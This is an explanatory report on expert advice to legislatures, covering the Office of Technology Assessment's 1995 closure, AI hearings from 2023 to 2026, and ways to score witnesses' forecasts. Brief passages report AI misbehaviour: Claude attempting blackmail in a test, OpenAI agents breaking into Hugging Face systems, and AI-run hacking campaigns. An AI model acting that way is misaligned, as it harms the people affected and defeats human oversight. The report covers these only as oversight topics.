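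Republicans won control of the House in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, including Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its work but said other agencies could do it. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, saying that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' questions. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving a smaller OTA into the Research Service for about $15 million a year, but Congress didn't adopt the plan. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

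Critics had also accused OTA of favouring Democrats, mainly citing its work in the 1980s on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. OTA doubted that the shield would work as Reagan first described it. Senator Jesse Helms called this work "pernicious and distorted", and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the programme. The United States has never deployed such a shield, so OTA's scepticism has been right so far, although that did not protect the office.

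Blair thinks OTA was closed less because of the missile reports than because it had few supporters in Congress. OTA worked mainly for committee leaders, and about a third of the members in 1995 were new and barely knew what it did. Closing it also let the majority claim to have abolished an entire agency, though this saved only about 1 percent of Congress's budget. Blair was defending his former employer, but his explanation fits the rules, which did not let ordinary members ask for studies.

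### What happened to the witness lists

The closure was sudden and affected some committees more than others, so Ban and colleagues used it as a natural experiment to test whether losing OTA changed whom committees invited to testify.

Between 1990 and 1995 two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, requested 55 OTA reports, while Small Business requested one. Ban and colleagues treated those two committees as affected by OTA's closure and the others as a comparison group. They measured how much the gap between the groups changed from its level in 1987–88. Suppose researchers' share of witnesses fell from 8 to 5 percent in the two committees and from 7 to 6 percent in the others. The estimated effect of the closure would be a loss of two percentage points, the first group's three-point loss minus the second group's one-point loss. This subtraction removes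 the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally.

Researchers' share of witnesses had moved roughly in parallel in the two groups before 1995. Afterwards, it fell by at least 24 percent at the heavy users relative to the others, and it stayed down through the two following Congresses. The total number of witnesses also fell, but soon recovered. Researchers' average share was 7.3 percent, so a 24 percent drop is about 1.8 percentage points, or one fewer researcher for every 57 witnesses.

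Committees invited fewer scientists after losing their technical office, rather than inviting more to replace it. Ban and colleagues argue that OTA's staff had helped committees find suitable experts and judge between them. If so, a good standing office makes hearings better, and the two are not really alternatives.

The main weakness is that House leaders also cut committee staff sharply in 1995. Comparing committees removes the effect of an equal cut only if every committee needed its staff equally. Finding a suitable scientist takes more work than inviting a trade association that is already asking to testify, so the same cut may have hurt the two technical committees more. Ban and colleagues name the staff cuts as a possible reason why committees could not make up for the loss of OTA. The result also rests on just those two committees, both under new Republican chairs who may have wanted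 different witnesses anyway. It is reasonable evidence that the 1995 cuts as a whole reduced the number of researchers at hearings. It is much weaker evidence of how much of that reduction came from closing OTA, and it doesn't show whether the advice got worse.

### The offices that exist now

The closest equivalent to OTA today is a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office. Congress began asking GAO for technology assessments in 2001, starting with a trial study on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Congress wanted the results by June 2002, and GAO published them that November. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 analysts and plans for 140, according to the Congressional Research Service. The team has since grown to well over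 100, about the size of OTA.

GAO now deals with slowness by publishing documents of different lengths. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GAO published a two-page explainer on generative AI in June 2023, its first full assessment in June 2024, and another on environmental and human effects in April 2025. GAO reported in the 2025 assessment that companies disclose too little for anyone to estimate the technology's energy and water use reliably. A permanent office evidently has the same trouble getting company data as the academics who testified about social media.

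The Congressional Research Service has about 600 employees, but they cover every subject that comes before Congress. Any member can ask it a question and get a confidential answer, sometimes within hours. It released a short briefing on generative AI in mid-2023. It works mostly from published material, which is a drawback when little has been published about a new technology.

Three European offices have stayed small:

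- Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has a few dozen people at most, including doctoral students on three-month placements. Its main product is a four-page briefing that outside experts review and that makes no recommendations. It published an introduction to AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI policy the next month.
- Germany's Bundestag pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its technology assessment office, which has a staff of roughly a dozen. A full study often takes a year or two, but the office published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, five months after the chatbot's release and before GAO's two-page explainer.
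- The European Parliament has a panel of members who choose subjects and commission most of the studies from outside researchers, with support from the parliament's own research service. Its work on AI includes a 2022 study of medical uses.

The German paper suggests that an office's speed depends more on what it tries to write than on how many people it employs. Nobody seems to have scored these offices' forecasts systematically, so there is no good way to tell which office is most accurate. In many of their publications, the offices describe a technology and its possible effects without saying which effects are likely, so there is often little to score.

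### Should Congress revive OTA?

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.

The disagreement is partly about whether legislators need an office at all. Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House when OTA closed, has said that members can get advice directly from scientists. Blair agrees that they get plenty of advice, but says a conversation between a Nobel laureate and a member of Congress often amounts to one person's word against another's. He once told a congressman, "What you really need, Congressman, is a house inspector", meaning someone independent who could check the claims. The hearings on nanotechnology and cryptocurrency support his view, because members had no way to check the witnesses' conflicting claims.

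It is harder to say whether the inspector should be a new agency. Blair thinks GAO's assessments have not fully benefited from the peer review and outside advisers that made OTA's reports strong. As of 2020, GAO also did this work under instructions in committee reports, and no law specifically assigned it the job, so Congress could drop it quietly. The National Academies also offer expertise, but they usually bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University has pointed out that members often want a reliable account of their options instead.

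However, Packard's complaint about duplication is much stronger now than it was in 1995, when GAO had no real technology assessment team. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and adding a small office for a science adviser. It didn't assess reviving OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO, so its report doesn't show whether a revived OTA would work better than a stronger GAO.

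A revived OTA would not be safe either, because it would again depend on a few committee leaders unless Congress changed the rules on requests. GAO is better protected because its audits are useful to many members, but it can still face cuts. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by nearly half, though Congress kept it about level.

GAO already has the staff and a wider range of publications, so the case for a separate OTA now depends mostly on its bipartisan board, which gave both parties an equal say in which studies went ahead. But Congress could create a similar board for GAO's technology team without opening another agency. Blair would accept either arrangement, though he thinks starting again would be easier.

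## Who advises legislatures on frontier AI, and how are their forecasts faring?

Congress held its best-known hearing on AI a month before GAO published its two-page explainer. On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who had founded AI companies and was known for challenging the industry's claims. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a voice cloned from his speeches. The printed record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

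Altman asked for regulation and agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke licences. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do most of the regulating.

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then said that Altman had never stated his worst fear, and that he doubted it was unemployment. Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus raised this. Senators might not have got that answer from a panel made up only of executives.

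Critics still thought Congress had started with the wrong person. CNBC (2023) reported that Altman had dined with dozens of House members the night before, and that one senator asked whether he would be qualified to run the new regulator. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said legislators could have asked the companies last. Others warned that a licensing agency might protect large companies from smaller rivals. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the idea that AI is too hard for Congress to understand "a convenient narrative" for the companies.

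The complaint was fair about that hearing but less so about the whole summer. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five witnesses at the committee's June hearing: the heads of RAND and of a Georgetown University research centre, a Harvard fellow, an investor, and the chief executive of Hugging Face. On 25 July Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The third witness was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

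Senator Josh Hawley asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and Amodei said he didn't remember exactly but suspected "low double digits" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The Senate has no disclosure rule that would have put this on the record beforehand, so Hawley relied on press reports.

### Closed forums and former insiders

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough and held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The Daily Beast's *Chuck Schumer's AI Summit Is Already a Bust* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests at the first. Schumer called the guest list balanced, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), while other groups objected to the forum being closed.

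Some later Senate AI Insight Forums had a more mixed group of guests. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists 17 guests at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks: seven from companies or investment firms, five from universities, four from nonprofits and one from a trade union federation. But the ninth, on national security, had 21 guests, and Miller counted only three of them as counterweights to the technology and defence industries.

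At the eighth forum, Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking) would lead to disaster. Robert Krueger had asked for a similar number in 1977 and got none, but several of the forum's guests gave one. Malo Bourgon, who runs a research institute concerned with AI risk, put it in double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He said afterwards that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest.

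Outsiders cannot check Russell's account because the forum was private. The guests had finally given legislators forecasts that researchers could score, but there is no public record of who said what. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the forum.

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four former insiders: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta; and Mitchell, who had worked at Google and had criticised the Altman hearing. Harris said that AI companies call for regulation in public while their lobbyists try to kill or weaken bills, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its best models. Like the social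 media whistleblowers, the four could describe what outsiders couldn't see, but they relied on memory rather than thousands of internal documents.

### Hearings in 2025 and 2026

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, the other three witnesses were also executives, from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that they asked for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) noted that senators asked him few hostile questions. Like the 2021 hearing with six cryptocurrency executives, the panel was flawed because no witness had much reason to challenge the others.

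On 21 May a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from the US Chamber of Commerce, the investment firm General Catalyst and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was the Democrats' witness. As the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* shows, the majority asked in its briefing memo how the European Union's AI law served as a cautionary tale, wording that left little doubt about the answer it wanted. The committee's Republicans had already put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which the House passed the morning after the hearing. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

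Witnesses before two smaller House panels made more forecasts. In June the select committee on China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In September an Oversight subcommittee heard from Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association; Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the record lists as the minority witness.

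By April 2026 members of both parties sounded more worried. Another Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives, academics and policy experts, soon after Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted serious government funding for safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

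### Counting the witnesses

The table covers the eight hearings described above and an April 2025 hearing on AI and competition. POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names two witnesses at the April hearing and lists written questions for two more. The table counts each appearance separately, so Altman counts twice. It groups witnesses by their employer at the time, except for the four former insiders, who have their own row because the subcommittee invited them for their old jobs. It excludes the forums and the roundtable.

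| Affiliation | 2023 (3 hearings) | 2024 (1) | 2025 (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Trade associations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Universities | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Former AI company insiders | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Regulators | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 11 | 4 | 18 | 33 |

Business accounts for 13 of the 33 witnesses, or 39 percent, compared with about 15 percent of all congressional witnesses between 1960 and 2018 in Ban and colleagues' data. Federal officials made up a quarter of witnesses in those data but only one of the 33 here, Alvaro Bedoya of the Federal Trade Commission, whom President Trump had just dismissed.

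These were mostly prominent hearings, not a random sample, and Congress held many others on AI. For example, a New York University computer scientist testified at a House hearing in April 2025, so Congress was still hearing from academics. But the shift from universities to think tanks is large, and all nine think-tank and advocacy witnesses in 2025 worked mainly on policy. Some also testified often. Thierer appeared at three House hearings on AI in three months, according to the R Street Institute.

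The British House of Lords drew on a wider group when its Communications and Digital Committee studied large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Over about seven months, the committee heard from 41 witnesses and read written evidence from anyone who sent it. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee made its own forecast that a catastrophe causing thousands of deaths in Britain was unlikely within three years (by February 2027), though it could not be ruled out. The committee also worried that the government depended too heavily on the industry for expertise.

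### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He wrote that if progress continued without appropriate guardrails, there was a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years.

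He left out that last condition when he spoke, according to Hendrix's transcript.

The forecast period ended in July 2026, or about June 2027 with the 30 percent margin applied to other estimates. The best experimental evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while working in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

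So at the two-year mark, AI did not supply everything a beginner needed. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A trained biologist might also gain more from the same model than a beginner does.

Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. This is close to what Amodei had described, and it came only two months after the end of his three-year period. However, a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having shown that it is.

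Amodei's forecast can't be scored, because the leading American companies did add guardrails and because no one can check afterwards whether there was a "substantial risk". He could have made it testable by predicting, for instance, that beginners with AI would complete the laboratory steps twice as often as beginners without it.

### Forecasts that can be checked

| Witness | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
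|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Without guardrails, a substantial risk of AI filling in the missing steps for biological weapons in 2–3 years | Guardrails on the leading American models | Cannot be scored |
| Amodei | Extraordinary insights across many sciences in 2–3 years | Famous problems solved in mathematics, less elsewhere | Partly right |
| Amodei | Similar misuse may be possible in cyberattacks | Largely automated spying campaign in 2025 | Right |
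| Marcus, 2023 | Outsiders will use AI to affect American elections | Russian and Iranian attempts in 2024 | Right |
| Russell, 2023 | AI can write personal disinformation for a million people "before lunch" | No known American campaign of this kind | Cannot be scored |
| Altman, 2023 | GPT-4 will eliminate some jobs and create better ones | Some jobs shrinking, cause and quality disputed | Cannot be scored |
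| Marcus | In 20 years people will laugh at how badly the AI of 2023 planned and reasoned | Much better planning and reasoning within 3 years | Partly right |
| Hammond, 2025 | AI will do 8-hour tasks in 8–14 months | Up to 27 hours by November 2026 | Right |
| Hammond | Superhuman AI mathematicians are plausible by the end of 2025 | Millennium Prize problem solved in September 2026 | Partly right |
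| Hammond | For a while AI will prove new theorems but fail at things people find trivial | Still true, especially of robots | Right |

None of the ten forecasts was plainly wrong, but this selection is too small to give a success rate, and five of the forecasts depend on words such as "may", "can", "risk" or "plausible".

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing most of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Models have since become much better at hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the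 start, so a real company might be harder to break into.

Blumenthal's cloned voice was a better guide to how AI would be used in elections than most of the testimony. Eight months later, a robocall used voice cloning to imitate President Biden. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and it sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Chatbots still give voters wrong information. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

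Altman and Marcus disagreed about jobs. Altman expected AI to follow the usual pattern, in which new technology destroys some jobs and creates better ones, but he gave no date. Marcus thought this time would be different but didn't know whether it would take ten years or a hundred. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found global call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Half of the call center workers in middle-income countries who leave find other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. This fits Altman's forecast of job losses better than his forecast of better jobs, but AI may not be the only cause.

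### Too cautious about the pace

Several witnesses who expected fast progress still underestimated it. Amodei told senators in 2023 that companies were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain from algorithms alone at about sixfold a year, three times Amodei's figure.

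METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using these measurements, Hammond said in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) that the best figure was two hours and 17 minutes and that two more doublings would take eight to 14 months, which implies about nine hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported up to 27 hours, three times as long.

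He was too optimistic about mathematics, but by less than a year. Turner Lee, on the same panel, was "far more skeptical" about general intelligence "for the foreseeable future". Her forecast can't be scored because she gave no date, but she was right that consumers were already losing money to voice-cloning scams.

Marcus's forecast about general intelligence looks worse. In May 2023 he said it was not that close and suggested "maybe" 50 years. No system yet matches people at everything, so he may still be right, but progress since then makes such a long wait look much less likely.

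### Forecasts not yet due

| Witness | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2025 | Companies could build "powerful AI", like a country of geniuses in a data centre | Early 2027 |
| Saunders, 2024 | General intelligence is plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI could take a few years or decades, with five years as the worrying case | July 2028 for the worrying case |
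| Hammond, 2025 | Human-level AI by about 2029 | 2029 |
| Hammond | AI will be building its own successors this decade | End of the decade |
| Montgomery, 2023 | IBM will train 30 million people in new skills | 2030 |
| Marcus, 2023 | General intelligence in perhaps 50 years | About 2073 |

Clark's forecast is the closest to its deadline. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said that such AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That fairly matches Clark's description, at least in mathematics. But he didn't say how many other subjects the geniuses had to master, so people will probably disagree about whether his forecast came true.

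These forecasts are not independent. Hammond cited Clark's date in his testimony and said his estimate of 2029 relied on Ray Kurzweil, who had published that date in 1999. A legislator who heard all three dates might have taken them for three separate pieces of evidence.

Members can also misstate a witness's forecast within minutes of hearing it. Nancy Mace, who chaired the September 2025 hearing, asked Hammond about Elon Musk's claim that the "singularity", the point at which AI begins improving itself with results no one can predict, could come in 2026. Hammond called that "pretty aggressive". The next Republican to speak, John McGuire, told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026", and nobody corrected McGuire.

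### Fast change and private evidence

Testimony on AI goes out of date much sooner than testimony on genes or nanotechnology did. METR now finds that the length of task AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The government printed the record of the May 2023 hearing in 2024. At the current pace, a record printed a year late would describe models that handle tasks a tenth as long as the newest models can. But witnesses' forecasts can also be checked sooner. Baltimore's forecast about gene therapy took 13 years to test, and Hammond's about eight-hour tasks took just over one.

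The evidence is harder to check. Amodei described Anthropic's biology study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He had a better reason for secrecy than the social media companies did, since publishing the details might help someone make a weapon. But the public still had to trust Anthropic, which made the product, when it warned of mass death within a stated time.

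Companies do volunteer some damaging results. Clark told the House that Claude had tried to blackmail an executive in an artificial test, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. Legislators learn other things only in private. Raja Krishnamoorthi knew to ask whether Claude could work out what a person had left out of a diary because Clark had told him at an earlier meeting about trying it.

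The direction of an interested witness's bias is also harder to predict on frontier AI. Russell thought money led people at the forum to deny the danger, while some of Altman's critics thought a company could gain by exaggerating it, because strict rules would burden smaller rivals more. Amodei's testimony doesn't fit either theory neatly. He told senators that the safety tests he recommended might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary, although his own company would have had to pass them.

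## How should advice on frontier AI be organised?

A legislature that wants better advice on frontier AI can invite different witnesses, ask them different questions or look for advice outside hearings. The table lists seven proposals, starting with those that have the most evidence behind them.

| Proposal | Best evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Commission a forecasting panel | Medians of many forecasts beat individuals in the 2022 tournament | Whether legislators would use the results |
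| Employ permanent technical staff | Two committees heard fewer researchers after the cuts of 1995 | Whether the advice got worse |
| Put a data-gathering researcher on each panel | Figures that outsiders could trace mostly held up | Whether members would listen |
| Protect employees who come forward | Haugen's documents revealed research that Facebook had kept private | Whether legal protection brings more people forward |
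| Ask witnesses for dated probabilities | Scores have identified good forecasters in tournaments | Whether witnesses would answer |
| Disclose more of witnesses' interests | None from hearings, and one discouraging experiment | Whether members would discount advice correctly |
| Hold hearings on old testimony | None | Whether they would improve later testimony |

The proposals for disclosure and for hearings on old testimony rest almost entirely on judgement. The other proposals also rest partly on judgement, because nobody has tried them on a committee and measured whether its decisions improved.

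### Disclosure and the choice of panel

A fuller disclosure form would ask witnesses about shares, company research grants and donations from company staff, none of which the House form covers. Donations matter a good deal in AI. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce publishes these figures voluntarily, but a witness from the nonprofit could complete the House form without mentioning them.

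The form would take little effort, but disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when volunteers weren't told of this incentive, and about $24 when they were. Volunteers made some allowance for the disclosed interest, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions.

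Members of Congress have staff and rival witnesses to correct them, so the effect may be smaller at a hearing. Disclosure probably helps staff decide which statements to check more than it helps members judge how far to discount them.

A Senate subcommittee tried something close to the data-gathering proposal on 30 September 2026. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into computer systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The witnesses included Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. Painter (2026) wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

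Such a witness takes up a seat, and the chair still chooses which researcher to invite. A bigger difficulty with AI is that researchers depend on the companies for much of their data. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cited Anthropic's own figure that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, complained in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises.

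### Turning a claim into a scored question

Kokotajlo also told the senators he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Few witnesses give both a date and a probability. His forecast still needs a criterion for judging whether it came true, because "automate" could mean anything from writing nearly all the code, which he said AI already did, to running a laboratory with no human researchers.

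One solution is to name a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute has an open question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A committee could combine a judge with a threshold:

*By 31 December 2028, will an outside evaluator with access to company records find that AI systems chose, ran and interpreted at least 90 percent of research projects at OpenAI or Anthropic for three consecutive months?*

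Suppose Kokotajlo accepted this wording and kept to 50 percent. The other two witnesses in the table are invented.

| Witness | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Company executive | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Sceptical professor | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average forecast | 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 |

For example, if the event happens, the professor scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Kokotajlo scores 0.25 either way, so we can't tell from this question alone whether he is a good forecaster.

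The three witnesses' Brier scores average 0.37 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't. The average of their forecasts scores better in both cases. This is always true of Brier scores when forecasters disagree, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A committee that doesn't know whom to believe can therefore do better by averaging the witnesses' forecasts than by picking one at random.

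The witness who scored best might have been lucky, so a committee would need dozens of questions to compare witnesses. It could get some answers sooner by also asking about lower thresholds and earlier dates, such as 50 percent of projects by the end of 2027. It would also need an evaluator with access to the records to determine the answers.

### Would witnesses become vaguer or stay away?

Scoring forecasts might make witnesses vaguer when they speak freely, though many are vague already. If staff wrote the questions and sent them to every witness in advance, a refusal to answer would at least be visible. George Wald and Maxine Singer both declined to give a number in 1977, when Robert Krueger asked them for one without warning.

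The committee should not penalise witnesses for answering "I don't know", as Langdon Winner did in 2003. Asking conditional questions, such as what will happen if Congress passes no AI law before 2028, would partly address Stuart Russell's objection that the outcome depends on people's decisions.

Some witnesses would probably stay away if their forecasts were scored publicly. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, which witnesses at a public hearing don't have. Executives have the most to lose from a bad score, but they already stay away for other reasons. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to the September hearing. A committee could deter fewer witnesses by publishing only the panel's combined score, but it would then learn less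 about whom to invite again.

Scoring wouldn't stop a witness with a stake in the outcome from misstating a probability either. Someone who believes the chance is 40 percent but says 10 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.33 instead of 0.24, the higher score being the worse one. The difference would hardly matter to a company that hopes to defeat a licensing law. Scores are more likely to influence people who value a reputation for forecasting, so it may be simpler to ask executives for facts and others for probabilities.

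### Going back to old testimony

A hearing to review old testimony would take a committee a morning and some staff time. Co-Equal's *Resources* notes that predictions made in debates on major bills can influence both votes and public opinion, so they are worth checking. Britain does something similar for laws. Since 2008, government departments have normally sent select committees a memorandum on how an Act has worked, three to five years after Parliament passed it.

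If a committee reviewed past forecasts, the majority might read out only its opponents' worst ones. Staff could prevent some of this by listing every dated forecast in a set of hearings before anyone looked up the results. These reviews are more practical for AI because some forecasts, like Samuel Hammond's about eight-hour tasks, can be checked while the members who heard them are still in office.

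### Technical staff and forecasting panels

Permanent staff can check a witness's claims after a hearing, an ability Congress lost when it closed OTA. They cost millions of dollars a year, and AI companies pay technical people far more than a legislature can. Even a well-staffed office can't analyse records it has no right to see, so GAO has had trouble estimating AI's energy use. The case for permanent staff is therefore strongest if a law also lets them, or an evaluator they can question, see company evidence.

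A forecasting panel would answer a set of written questions and report the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Choosing the most accurate group of participants over the least accurate would have improved it by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The best argument against paying for a panel is that extending the current trend did as well as the panel, and one analyst with a spreadsheet could do that in an afternoon. But many of the things legislators need to know, such as how companies will respond to a new law, have no trend to extend. A committee could ask for both the panel's median forecast and the extended trend, and investigate any large difference between them.

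### Protected routes for employees

Kokotajlo told the Senate that he left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. When he left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise not to criticise it, and he risked losing shares he had already earned if he didn't. He refused, and OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it. A legislature that hears only from people who have resigned will hear about problems late, and only from those who can afford to leave.

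California passed a law in 2025 that protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It also requires these companies to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The closest American model for giving such staff a route to legislators may be the 1998 law that lets intelligence employees take urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general.

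Companies can reasonably object that an employee might reveal trade secrets or the details of a dangerous capability. An employee may also hold a grudge or know only some of the facts. A small group of staff with secure offices could receive an employee's complaint and check it before any public hearing. Frances Haugen's case suggests that the staff should ask for documents before opinions.

### Four expert panels

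Governments have already set up several expert bodies on AI.

| Body | Who chooses members | What they may see | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yoshua Bengio as chair for the writers, governments for an advisory panel | Mainly published research | Bengio has the final say, and participating governments receive the report |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | European Commission, after an open call for up to 60 experts | Company information, if the Commission agrees to request it | The Commission's AI Office and national regulators |
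| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation, for 40 places | Mainly published research | The General Assembly |
| California's 2025 working group | Governor Gavin Newsom for its three leaders | Published research and public comments | The governor |

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest of these, with about 100 experts. It summarises what researchers know and disagree about without recommending policies. This keeps many governments involved, but leaves legislators to work out what to do, as OTA's lists of options did. The report has also been hard to keep current. OpenAI announced important test results after the writers had finished the January 2025 edition, so Bengio added a note about them. The team published two shorter updates that autumn instead of waiting for the next full edition.

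Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has members from around the world but no power over the American companies that hold much of the evidence.

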